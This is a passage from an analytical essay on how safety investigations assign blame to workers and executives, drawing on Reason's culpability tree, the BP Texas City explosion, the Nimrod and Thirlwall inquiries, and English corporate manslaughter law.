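2. Had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorized drug? If so, a medical reason for taking it counts as mitigation.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, this may be a reckless violation. Otherwise the fault lies more with the system.
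4. Would a similarly qualified person probably have acted the same way? If so, the error is blameless, although someone with a history of unsafe acts may need training or a different job.
5. If a similar person would have acted differently, was this one badly trained, badly selected or inexperienced? If so, the error is still largely blameless. If not, it may be negligent.

Reason illustrates mitigating circumstances for drug use with a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi in 1975. The co-pilot misheard an instruction and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the airfield. The captain pulled up just in time. The co-pilot had been treating a tapeworm with unauthorized drugs that caused drowsiness. Reason considers this wrong but less blameworthy than taking drugs for pleasure.

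In the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, the investigator imagines a colleague with comparable qualifications in place of the person being judged, facing the same events as they appeared at the time. Johnston thought that if the colleague would probably have done the same, blame would only obscure the faults in the system. Reason suggests also asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made the same mistake.

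Failing the test does not prove guilt. A technician's faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. A properly trained technician would probably have done the wiring differently, but this one was largely self-taught and inadequately supervised, so Reason attributes the error mainly to the system.

The tree also relies on the legal distinction between recklessness and negligence. A reckless person deliberately takes an unjustifiable risk. Whether a risk is justifiable depends on the likelihood of harm and the activity's value to society. A negligent person causes harm that a reasonable and prudent person would have foreseen and avoided, so someone can be negligent without noticing any danger.

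### Marx's three categories

In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx sorts conduct into human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. A driver who drifts over the speed limit without noticing has made a human error. A nurse who skips an identity check because she thinks she knows the patient is engaging in at-risk behaviour, because the shortcut seems safe to her. A drunk driver is reckless because he chooses to endanger others.

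An organization that follows Marx's approach consoles a person who made an error and looks for ways to make that error less likely. It coaches people who engage in at-risk behaviour and removes the incentives for it, and it punishes recklessness. Marx wants the response to depend on the person's choice, not the outcome. A surgeon who skips the final check before an operation has made the same choice whether or not he then operates on the wrong side.

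The boundary between at-risk and reckless behaviour shifts with local custom. Marx says that everyone would condemn a surgeon who did not scrub before operating, yet hospitals tolerate poor hand hygiene on ward rounds. This can look reckless to an outsider. Marx has also changed his categories of behaviour. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) records that he listed four in 2001, including negligent conduct and knowing violations, and five in 2019.

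### Who draws the line

Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, argues that people assign culpability to an act afterwards, by choosing one description of the act over others, rather than discovering it through investigation. He thinks each of Reason's questions only raises more questions. For instance, calling a departure from procedure a "violation" already assumes that the rule was right, and one expert may see deficient training where another sees training above the industry standard. Dekker concludes that who draws the line between acceptable and culpable conduct matters more than where they draw it. Darby (2012), in *Line Drawing*, quotes Dekker's later complaint that telling organizations to sort conduct into errors, at-risk acts and recklessness is "really quite useless", because somebody must still have the power to do the sorting.

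People with that power may use it to protect themselves. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, describe the inquiries into two Boeing 737 crashes, in which the manufacturer's representatives insisted that the pilots had pressed the wrong rudder pedal. The rudder's control units turned out to need a very expensive repair, and crashes of this kind then stopped. Dekker and Nyce also quote Charles Perrow's explanation that inquiries often blame operators because blaming the design would mean costly refits and blaming management would threaten the people in charge.

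Somebody still has to decide which conduct is culpable. A company that finds a technician drunk at work, for example, must decide whether to let him return. Robert Wachter made a similar point when he interviewed Dekker for PSNet, describing just culture as a practical attempt to balance a systems approach with the need to draw lines. Dekker accepts that people can and must make such judgments, but objects to guidance that treats them as facts about the act. Courts also have to interpret phrases such as "reasonable care", and few people think this makes the law of negligence useless. Dekker's objection is better understood as a reason to choose the people who apply a test as carefully as the test itself.

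He discusses several possible judges, including professional disciplinary boards and prosecutors who work within the industry's regulator. A regulator that employs prosecutors might pursue an individual to play down its own poor oversight. Companies have a similar conflict of interest. The manager who applies Reason's tree to a technician usually reports, directly or indirectly, to the executive who set the technician's workload, and nobody below that executive has the authority to apply the tree to her.

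### A chief executive cuts the maintenance budget

A hypothetical company runs 40 fuel depots and spends £8 million a year on maintenance. The chief executive plans to cut this to £6 million to meet a profit target she proposed to the board herself. Her chief engineer warns in a memo that the cut would raise the yearly chance of a major fire at each depot from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 1,000, and that a fire would do about £200 million of damage. The internal auditor then warns her that a third of the alarms that stop tanks overflowing are already overdue for testing. She makes the cut anyway. The next year a technician, who now covers twice as many depots, signs off an alarm test he has not done. A tank overflows, and the resulting fire kills three people.

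The technician knowingly broke a procedure, but his workload had made it unworkable, so under Reason's tree the fault lies more with the system. By the same test, the chief executive is even less culpable.

| Reason's question | Answer for the chief executive | A better question for an executive |
|---|---|---|
| Did she intend the action and its consequences? | She intended the cut but not the fire | What risk to other people did she knowingly accept? |
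| Had she taken alcohol or drugs? | No | The same question, though it will rarely matter |
| Did she knowingly break a procedure? | No, she had authority to set the budget | Did she stop others from being able to follow procedures? |
| Would a similar person have done the same? | Probably, because her competitors made similar cuts | Would a careful person with her information and powers have done the same? |
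| Was she badly trained or inexperienced? | The tree does not reach this question, because she passed the substitution test | Did she get expert advice, and did she have good reasons for rejecting it? |
| Does she have a history of unsafe acts? | None on record | Has she dismissed similar warnings before, here or in earlier jobs? |

The tree therefore classifies her decision as a blameless error, partly because the harm was remote and statistical. On the engineer's figures, the chance of at least one major fire across the 40 depots in five years rises from about 5% to 18%. She would still have more than an 80% chance of avoiding one, and might gain a reputation for efficiency. Marx's principle of judging the choice is therefore even more useful for executives than for surgeons, because a board that waits for a disaster will seldom examine such a decision.

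The same figures help show whether the risk was justifiable. The cut adds 3 percentage points to the company's yearly chance of a fire, so the expected extra damage is 0.03 × £200 million = £6 million a year. That is three times the saving, before counting any deaths. After a fire, she could say that it might have happened without the cut, as a quarter of such fires would have on these figures, but that does not affect whether she was right to take the risk.

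Another difficulty is that she set the conditions that excuse the technician. If investigators write only that "the system" made his procedure unworkable, they leave out who decided his workload. She may say that the profit target likewise gave her no choice, but she proposed the target. If the board had imposed it over her objections, she would have a better excuse and the directors would have more to explain.

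The substitution test fails with executives for a different reason. It works for technicians because what their colleagues would have done is good evidence of what the working conditions allowed. Chief executives partly create the conditions in their industry, and boards may hire them because they are willing to make cuts. If every fuel company neglects maintenance, any replacement from the industry would probably do the same, so every chief executive would pass the test.

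An investigator can apply the substitution test by asking what a careful person would have done, rather than a typical competitor, and include people from outside the industry in making that judgment. Competitors' conduct still matters because it may show that a company that spent more would have lost business, in which case a regulator needs to set a minimum for everyone. But hindsight can more easily distort what investigators expect of an imagined careful person than of an actual colleague, so they should rely on documents written before the fire.

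Under Marx's categories, the result depends on what the chief executive believed. The cut was not a slip, because she had time to think about it. If she believed the engineer, she was reckless and deserves punishment. If she had persuaded herself that engineers always exaggerate, her decision looks like at-risk behaviour, for which Marx recommends coaching. This approach is gentler on chief executives who easily believe what suits them. The board should therefore ask whether she had grounds for disbelieving the engineer, such as a second estimate.

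### Revised questions for leaders

These difficulties suggest a different set of questions for executives and directors:

- **What did they know, or avoid knowing?** This includes reports they discouraged or left unread.
- **What did they control?** This includes the targets, budgets and workloads that limited what other people could do.
- **Which alternatives did they have?** A leader with no good option may still have had a less dangerous one.
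- **How did they treat warnings?** Investigators should look for a reply, a check of the facts and a recorded reason for any decision not to act.
- **Did they match goals to resources?** If they cut the money or staff, they should also have reduced the work or shown that fewer resources were enough.

The questions about knowledge, control and alternatives adapt Dennis Thompson's treatment of ignorance and compulsion. The question about resources follows Diane Vaughan's proposal for top administrators. Lady Justice Thirlwall's recent inquiry in England supports asking about both warnings and resources. It examined how the Countess of Chester Hospital responded to concerns about Lucy Letby, a nurse convicted of murdering seven babies, but did not re-examine the convictions. Lowden (2026) reports in *Thirlwall Inquiry* that Thirlwall found a "profound failure of management, governance and safeguarding"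 and criticized the NHS's "no blame" culture.

The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Recommendations* include a protocol for managers who hear that a health worker may have deliberately harmed a patient. Managers must act immediately on any concern raised in good faith, whether or not they believe it. They may drop a concern only if it is obviously irrational or malicious, and they must record that assessment. A fuel company could similarly require executives to record why they rejected a serious warning, even though it could not stop work after every complaint about maintenance.

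On resources, the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Training and regulation of managers* makes senior managers responsible for ensuring that a hospital has enough qualified staff with the tools to treat patients, though it acknowledges that spending decisions are difficult. It also records General Sir Gordon Messenger's evidence that too many people reach the top of the NHS without proven skills. A board that appoints such a person shares responsibility for what follows. But an inexperienced chief executive can still ask for advice, whereas the technician at Clapham Junction may not have known he needed it.

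The fuel company chief executive's decision to make the cut looks reckless by these tests, unless she had good grounds for rejecting the warnings. She knew of the danger and controlled both the budget and the target. She could have accepted a lower profit, closed some depots or delayed the cut until staff had tested the alarms.

Different facts would change this conclusion. Suppose an independent engineer had checked the memo and found that the added risk was a tenth of the estimate. The expected extra damage would then be £0.6 million a year, compared with a saving of £2 million. She might still have been wrong to go ahead, but it would be much harder to call her reckless. If her deputy had hidden both warnings from her, investigators would need to find out whether she had made people afraid to bring her bad news.

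Asking executives such questions probably does less damage to reporting than punishing front-line staff. Dekker cites a 50% drop in incident reports after prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a near miss. A company's accounts already show a budget cut, so the company does not depend on its chief executive to report it. But she might tell her staff to stop putting warnings in writing, so missing records should also prompt questions.

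### How England regulates senior health service managers

NHS chief executives who are not clinicians have no professional regulator that can strike them off. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, the scandals at Stafford and Winterbourne View hospitals showed that poorly performing directors could move from one NHS trust to another. Directors must pass a "fit and proper person" test. An official review of the test recommended a power to bar people for serious misconduct, but the government at the time did not accept the recommendation.

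A later government adopted the idea in *Leading the NHS* (2025). The Health and Care Professions Council, which already regulates several health professions, would keep a list of people barred from senior NHS management. The scheme would cover board directors and their direct reports in NHS trusts and in the boards that buy local health services. In the consultation, 92% of respondents supported regulating managers, as did 79% of the managers who replied.

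The barring scheme has moved slowly. The government expected Parliament to consider the legislation in the second half of 2026 and the HCPC to start within 12 months of its passage. In November 2025 the health minister Karin Smyth (2025), in *NHS*, promised only that legislation would come within the current Parliament, which can run until 2029. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations* (2026), published on 15 September, still listed the scheme among its "plans".

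It is unclear whether the scheme would cover a decision like the one at the fuel company. *Leading the NHS* gives criminal offences, deliberate bullying and harassment, and dishonesty as examples of serious misconduct. A hospital chief executive who cut maintenance after two warnings might have done none of these things. The government also wants to keep ordinary performance management out of the scheme, partly to prevent scapegoating. *Professional regulation still more questions than answers*, from the health managers' union MiP, calls for a clear definition of what would lead to a ban. Ministers had also not decided whether the HCPC could impose a lesser sanction.

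The consultation asked whether leaders should have a statutory duty to record, consider and respond to safety concerns. Such a duty would have covered much of the question about warnings. Respondents overwhelmingly supported it, but the government declined to create it, saying that it would be hard to enforce and could make staff less open. The government promised instead to hold leaders accountable for their organizations' procedures for handling concerns.

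The scheme also leaves out some officials who limit what hospital leaders can do. The government excluded managers at NHS England, the national body that runs the service, because it plans to abolish that body and move its functions into the health department. The 2026 Health Bill would abolish NHS England and give the Health Secretary more power to direct NHS organizations, according to the Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?* (2026). A hospital director could then more often say, perhaps truthfully, that someone else made the decision, and the HCPC would have no power over whoever did.

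The statutory duty of candour applies to organizations. Since 2014 NHS trusts have had to be open with patients and families, and apologize, when a serious enough safety incident occurs. Doctors and nurses also have individual duties of candour, which their own regulators enforce. In 2025 the government said the statutory duty worked well in some places but was "underwhelming in totality". It was reviewing how to make providers and their leaders comply, and developing a "Hillsborough Law" that would place a duty of candour on all public servants.

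The Health Secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament in September 2026 that the Thirlwall Inquiry had found failures in "the most basic duty of candour" (Department of Health and Social Care, *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry*, 2026). The hospital had withheld information from parents for years, and the inquiry described "an exercise in spin" to avoid calling the police. Cooper promised a full response to the inquiry's 17 recommendations. The statutory duty of candour already applied to the hospital during the events she described, between 2015 and 2018, so a duty on the organization was evidently not enough to make its leaders tell parents what they knew.

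## Tracing accidents to budgets and executive pay

In 2004, managers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, adopted a just culture policy for dealing with workers who broke safety rules, and the head of the refinery used punishment more to create a "culture of discipline". On 23 March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. Investigators traced it partly to budget decisions. The policy did not apply to those decisions because they broke no site rule. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine anyone.

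### The explosion at Texas City

That morning, workers restarted a unit that made ingredients for petrol, after a month of maintenance. The unit included a 170-foot tower that separated light liquids from heavier ones. The operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out, although the startup procedure required them to send some to storage. The tower's level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. At 1.04 pm the liquid stood 158 feet high, while the control room screen showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm also failed to sound.

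Liquid then overflowed into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the rising pressure opened the relief valves. These sent the liquid to a drum with a tall stack open to the air. The drum was a 1950s design, and neither BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, had connected it to a flare, which would have burned off the vapours safely. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The people who died were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

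An investigator could have found plenty of operator error, but the man in the control room had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, sleeping five or six hours a night. He was also running two other units, and the supervisor who knew this one had left for a family emergency. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range. The operator would probably pass James Reason's substitution test, because others there had often done much the same, though to a lesser degree.

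### From the control room to the cost target

The CSB modelled its work on the investigation into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which had looked for organizational as well as technical causes. The CSB traced most of what went wrong on the day of the accident to earlier decisions.

| What went wrong on the day | Earlier decision |
|---|---|
| One tired operator ran three units | BP merged two control room jobs into one in 1999, and managers did not fully adopt a 2001 recommendation to use two operators for startups |
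| Operators had little training for abnormal conditions | The refinery cut its central training staff from 28 to 8 |
| A level gauge and two other instruments were faulty | Managers knew of the faults but allowed the startup before anyone had repaired them |
| The stack had no flare | Engineers proposed one in 2002, and BP chose a cheaper option |
| Trailers stood close to a hazardous unit | Staff ticked off the safety review of the site without properly analysing the danger |

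Several of these decisions saved money, and the investigators traced the savings to senior management. In 1999, after the merger with Amoco, BP's group chief executive set a target of cutting each business unit's cash costs by at least 25% by 2001. The head of refining told his executive committee that this was more a directive than a loose target. Texas City came close to meeting it. Managers there cut maintenance, inspection staff, training courses and fire drills. They also reduced capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by $33 million, or 45%, in one year.

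The head of one BP refinery refused to meet the target in full because he thought it was unsafe after years of earlier cuts. His refusal shows that someone could see the danger at the time and that a manager in his position had some room to resist.

BP's executives shared responsibility for the refinery's condition with Amoco, the previous owner. Maintenance spending there fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco. Because BP inherited a plant that already needed money, it was less responsible for the decline, but its uniform 25% cut is harder to defend.

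BP disputed the finding about budgets. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, a spokesman said the company's own investigation had not identified funding as a root cause. The evidence linking budgets to the explosion is better for some decisions than for others. It would have cost money to employ a second operator, who might have noticed that nothing was leaving the tower, or to install a properly designed flare system, which might have contained the release. In late 2004, refining executives asked for a 25% cut in the 2005 budget, and the refinery's head persuaded them to restore less than half of it. That request shows a good deal about their priorities, but it can hardly explain an explosion in March 2005 involving equipment that was already faulty.

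### What the executives knew

In 2002 a new site director found the refinery "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which executives in London also saw. The study warned of a possible major accident, citing more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years. BP's vice-president for refining asked how the site had got into such poor condition, and a follow-up analysis attributed its condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. That same month the vice-president told the heads of BP's refineries that refining was in a financial "crisis mode".

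The executives responded to the study in part. Total maintenance spending at Texas City rose by a third in 2003–2004, though much of the increase paid for breakdowns. The study had requested money mainly for infrastructure such as docks and storage tanks. It also recommended a further review of the process units, where the explosion later happened, but nobody carried out that review. An executive could therefore say that the spending followed the study's recommendations, but he could not say that anyone had told him the process units were sound.

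Later warnings were blunter. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". In February, refinery managers told two senior refining executives about these findings, the deaths and the concern about budget cuts. A site plan dated 15 March, eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

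The group chief executive may have known less. Staff combined the refineries' safety reports before they reached him, and the 2004 summary described "real advancements" in safety without mentioning the three deaths. This looks like what Diane Vaughan calls structural secrecy, but it only partly excuses him, because he was ultimately responsible for the reporting system. A board committee monitored safety, but no board member was responsible for checking how BP prevented major accidents. Shareholders later alleged a similar weakness in a case against Boeing's directors.

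Saying that "BP ignored warnings" would treat all these people alike. The strongest case is against the refining executives, who heard repeated warnings and still asked for cuts. The case against the chief executive rests more on the 1999 target, which he applied to every business unit regardless of its condition.

### Bonuses and rare disasters

In July 2004 the Texas City refinery reported its lowest ever rate of personal injuries. Senior executives considered stepping in further at the refinery but did not, because that rate had improved. Meanwhile, the number of times a hazardous substance escaped from its pipe or tank rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

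Injury rates mostly count slips, falls and similar accidents, which happen often enough for a yearly rate to be informative. Explosions are rare and have different causes, such as corroded pipes and broken gauges. A refinery can reduce falls by training workers to hold the handrail and still leave its relief valves untested. CBS News quotes an independent panel's conclusion that BP "mistakenly interpreted" better injury rates as a sign that it was controlling these larger dangers, a task engineers call process safety.

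In *Failure to Learn* (2008), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins links this mistake to bonuses that directed managers' attention to costs and personal injuries and away from major hazards. According to the CSB, "cost leadership" determined 50% of the bonus under the refinery's plan, and safety determined 10%. For 2003–2004, the only safety measure was the injury rate, in which a death counted for no more than any other injury. Senior leaders had separate performance contracts, which typically gave less than 20% of the weight to health, safety and the environment and did not measure process safety.

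An example shows why a rare disaster barely affects annual pay. Suppose a refinery manager can earn a bonus of up to $100,000 a year under the Texas City weights, including $50,000 for meeting the cost target and $10,000 for the safety measure. She can meet the cost target only by postponing maintenance, which raises the yearly chance of a major explosion from 1% to 2%.

Postponing the work earns her $50,000. If an explosion would cost her the safety payment, the added risk lowers her expected bonus by 0.01 × $10,000 = $100. If an explosion would cost her the whole bonus, the reduction is still only 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000.

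The calculation is different for the company. The Texas City explosion caused financial losses of more than $1.5 billion. An extra 1% annual chance of such a loss costs an average of $15 million a year (0.01 × $1.5 billion), before counting any deaths. If postponing the maintenance saves $5 million, the company loses money on average, even though the manager benefits. She may also have left before an accident happens, since Texas City had nine plant managers in the decade after 1997.

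Few managers would calculate like this, and nearly all would be horrified by an explosion. The weights also don't prove that bonuses caused the cuts, since the 25% target was an order. The example shows only that the bonus gave managers a reason to accept the target and almost no reason to resist it.

The refinery's own records provide some evidence that pay affected safety work. Managers tracked the share of tasks from process safety reviews that staff had completed. In 2003 they dropped this measure from the bonus formula. Completion fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change. Budgets were also tight in those years, so the bonus change may not fully explain the fall.

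Hopkins favours putting process safety into pay agreements. Companies can measure things that change every year, such as leaks, overdue inspections and failed tests of relief valves. But people may improve these figures without making the plant safer. Staff at Texas City already had a habit of ticking off safety tasks that nobody had done, and an internal inquiry into a 2004 fire warned that the refinery's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes". A bonus for reporting few leaks could make that worse.

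### Naming people: the Baker Panel and the Nimrod Review

At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under the former US secretary of state James Baker to examine safety at its five American refineries. Its 11 members included Nancy Leveson, whose systems approach treats accidents as failures of control. The panel's remit did not include establishing the causes of the explosion. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) identified failings at all five sites.

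The panel nevertheless criticized the chief executive, John Browne, by name. MarketWatch (2007) reported the panel's view that he had focused too much on environmental issues and too little on safety at his refineries. The panel believed that the refineries would probably have performed better if he had shown "comparable leadership" on process safety. The criticism was mild, was introduced with the words "in hindsight", and did not accuse him of disregarding a particular warning. But it shows that people who analyse systems can also judge the chief executive.

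The CSB instead identified executives by their posts. Its statement that the "BP Group Chief Executive" ordered the 25% cut identifies Browne as clearly as his name would. Unlike the panel's remark about leadership, it also connects him to a specific decision, which matters more than whether he is named.

The Nimrod Review (2009) combined both approaches. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. An RAF board of inquiry concluded that leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. For the review, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined why nobody had dealt with this danger earlier. BAE Systems had prepared the Nimrod's safety case, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe to fly. A Ministry of Defence team managed the work, and another company, QinetiQ, gave independent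 advice. Haddon-Cave found that all three had done the job badly, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

He also described a ministry distracted by reorganization and cuts, including a target to reduce logistics costs by 20%. The review's subtitle was "A failure of leadership, culture and priorities". Yet he named and criticized ten people: five from the ministry, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. Two of the ten were former heads of defence logistics. He argued that they should all answer personally because their conduct had fallen well below what one could reasonably expect at the time from people of their rank and role. This standard guards against hindsight, at least in principle, and is more demanding for a general than for a junior engineer.

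Naming people in this way raises serious objections. Public criticism can end a career, and the people named had no trial in which to cross-examine witnesses. British inquiries normally warn people of criticism and consider their replies before publishing, but this only partly makes up for the lack of a trial. The choice of names is also open to dispute, because pressure to save money came from government policy and none of the ten was a minister. A general under orders to cut costs has some excuse, though how much depends on how free he was to decide where the cuts fell.

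Naming people may also make witnesses less willing to talk, which is why air accident investigators usually avoid blame. This was less of a problem in the Nimrod case because the RAF had finished its technical inquiry before Haddon-Cave began assigning responsibility, though witnesses in later inquiries may still be more guarded. Separating the technical inquiry from the inquiry into responsibility seems a reasonable compromise, provided that the latter takes place.

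### "Poor safety culture" as a finding

The CSB told reporters that BP had a "broken safety culture" (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). Safety culture usually means the values and habits that shape how an organization's members deal with danger. Investigators have often used the phrase since the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, and the NTSB later applied it to Uber's self-driving car programme.

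Strauch (2015), in *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?*, argues that investigators should not try to assess safety culture directly. Strauch worked at the NTSB but was giving his own views. He notes that researchers do not agree on a definition and that questionnaires mostly record attitudes, which an accident can change. Investigators also do not have time to live among the staff long enough to understand their culture. Documents that suggest a good culture prove little either. In 2012 a cargo ship struck a bridge in Kentucky even though audits of its safety system had found only minor problems.

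Strauch, however, cites a study of American nuclear plants that found a link, though only a moderate one, between better survey results and fewer safety problems. Surveys may therefore help a company spot trouble before an accident, but using them to explain a particular accident afterwards is much harder.

Strauch proposes that investigators examine specific actions and decisions instead. They would establish what went wrong, whether the error was organizational, and whether the accident would have happened without it. They would then ask whether managers had disregarded information they had or an obvious danger. He applies this test to a 2009 collision between two Washington subway trains that killed nine people. Managers knew that a signalling circuit kept failing after repairs, but they did not slow the trains.

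The test has a weakness when top executives make the decision. Strauch borrows a definition of organizational errors as "unintended deviations from organizational expectations". BP's 25% target was deliberate, and it set the expectations everyone else had to meet. Read literally, the definition covers a manager who skips an inspection but not the executive whose budget led her to skip it. Strauch's other questions work well for executives, so investigators could drop this condition.

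In *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Silbey (2009) objects that talk of safety culture hides differences in power and interests within an organization. If safety depends on everyone's shared values, everyone seems equally responsible for it, and attention often settles on the workers with the least authority. She found hardly any mention of power or conflict in the literature promoting safety culture.

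The Texas City case supports her on this point. Workers told the consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophes, while executives were praising the refinery's injury rate. Saying that the refinery had a single bad culture hides this disagreement and the fact that the workers who feared a catastrophe did not control the budget.

The Baker Panel's report fits her argument less well. She observes that it uses "safety culture" more than 390 times, and she calls the phrase a "mantra" for hazardous organizations. But she accuses BP, not the panel, of a shallow idea of culture focused on what individuals did. She acknowledges that the panel placed responsibility on the corporate board and criticized underfunded safety programmes. Using the phrase did not stop the panel from examining the board's role, though a less determined panel could have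 written about safety culture instead.

### Decisions and conditions

Silbey's discussion of fatigue shows how much the wording of a finding matters. BP listed worker fatigue among the root causes of the explosion, while the Baker Panel attributed the fatigue to management's reliance on routine overtime instead of hiring more people. Both explanations are systemic, and both may be true. But a reader told only that workers were fatigued might respond by telling operators to sleep more. The panel's finding identifies a management decision, so a board or regulator can ask the managers why they made it.

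A report identifies a decision if it establishes who made it, at least by job title, and when. It should also set out what they knew, what else they could have done and how the decision contributed to the accident. A report that lists "inadequate training", "cost pressure" and "poor culture" may be accurate and still leave a parliamentary committee unsure whom to question. The CSB report identifies a decision in its account of the 1999 target, but its conclusion that BP "lacked a reporting and learning culture" describes a condition.

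Investigators will not find a decision behind every condition. Some of Texas City's startup procedures had become outdated, and perhaps nobody chose to leave them that way. In such cases, investigators can follow Dennis Thompson's proposal and recommend who should be responsible for the problem from now on.

The CSB did this by addressing its recommendations to particular bodies, including BP's board, the refinery and the workplace safety regulator, and then tracking the responses. By 2025 it had closed 25 of 26, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). That is a good record for an agency that cannot compel anyone to act, but a closed recommendation does not guarantee that a company has learned. The CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) notes that the agency had to refer to Texas City again in its report on a fatal fire at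 the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five refineries that the Baker Panel had examined.

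## How courts treat directors after a systemic finding

An investigator who traces an accident to an executive's decision usually has no power to judge that decision. In aviation, investigators deliberately limit themselves to explaining what happened, to help prevent a recurrence, and leave blame and liability to courts, prosecutors and regulators. How well this arrangement holds executives accountable depends on what those bodies do with a systemic finding, which they have had to decide after the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

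### Why air accident investigators do not assign blame

The international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, publishes as *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024). SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the main principle, that prevention is the "sole objective" of an investigation. Many countries have copied this principle into their own law. The British version, *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*, is almost word for word the same.

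Annex 13 restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than accident investigation, mainly because witnesses who fear punishment tend to keep quiet. A national authority can still release them if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. In the United States, Congress has barred litigants from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in damages suits, but they can use the facts its investigators collect.

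The arrangement makes it harder to hold people accountable. A prosecutor has to gather much of the evidence again, often years later, and prove the case to a higher standard. If nobody brings a case, a rule meant to protect frightened witnesses also protects the executives whose decisions the investigators described, though they need it less because their budgets are already on record.

### The prosecution of P&O

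On the evening of 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water poured in and the ship capsized, killing 193 people, according to Douglas's *Master or Servant*. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer had not made sure anyone was there to close them. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut unless someone told him otherwise.

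Mr Justice Sheen, who led the public inquiry, criticized all three men and the managers on shore. A sister ship had sailed with its doors open in 1983, also because a crew member was asleep. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers had treated the request as a joke. Sheen concluded that the whole company, "from top to bottom", was infected with "the disease of sloppiness", and that the directors did not properly understand their duties.

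Prosecutors charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter. The judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but in October 1990 he stopped the trial. The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reported that he found too little evidence to convict the company or five of the individuals, including the captain. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the chief officer and the assistant bosun.

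The case against the company failed because of the identification doctrine, under which a company could be guilty of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty. Prosecutors could not add together the faults of several people, none of whom was guilty alone. *Corporate Manslaughter* (Marson and Ferris, 2019) describes the doctrine as a serious obstacle to prosecuting companies.

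Suppose one director ignores the captains' request for a door indicator light, another never asks who is in charge of safety on board, and a third approves a timetable that requires the chief officer to be on the bridge before the doors are shut. Each is careless, but not enough to be guilty of manslaughter. Together they run ferries with no reliable way of knowing whether the doors are closed, which looks like gross negligence. Under the identification doctrine, the company is not guilty of manslaughter because no single director is.

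Courts' refusal to add up different people's faults is fair to individuals, since nobody should go to prison for her colleagues' carelessness added to her own. It is much harder to defend when the defendant is a company, which chose how to divide the work among its managers. The doctrine turned the problem of many hands into a legal defence that was most useful to large organizations. After four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, a court convicted both the company that ran the activity centre and its owner, Peter Kite. Godalming College's *History of corporate manslaughter* explains that Kite owned the company and was directly in charge of the centre. This made the company's directing mind easy for prosecutors to identify.

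The individual P&O defendants benefited from a different rule, which was that reckless manslaughter at the time required an obvious risk. Witnesses from the ferry industry said that they had not thought the risk of sailing with open doors was obvious. James Reason's substitution test has the same weakness when a whole industry shares a bad practice.

The P&O case is the clearest legal example of diluted responsibility, but Sheen's systemic findings did not cause the dilution. They gave prosecutors a reason to charge the company and its managers, but the law provided no way to use them. The directors would have faced even less legal risk if Sheen had blamed only the assistant bosun, who was asleep.

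### What the 2007 Act changed

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 replaced the identification doctrine for this offence. An organization is now guilty if the way it managed or organized its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care to the victim. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach, but no single manager has to be guilty. Jurors can consider several senior managers' failings together, along with any attitudes or accepted practices in the organization that encouraged the failure. Much of what Sheen found would now help prosecutors prove their case.

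An individual cannot be guilty of corporate manslaughter under the Act, even by helping to commit it, so prosecutors who want to charge a director have to prove an ordinary crime such as gross negligence manslaughter. The Act also excludes a public authority's decisions about public policy, including how to allocate public money. A hospital trust could be guilty over the way it ran a ward, but a minister's decision about the hospital's budget would not make the health department guilty. A company may also escape conviction if its senior managers delegated safety to people below them, unless delegating it was itself a gross failure.

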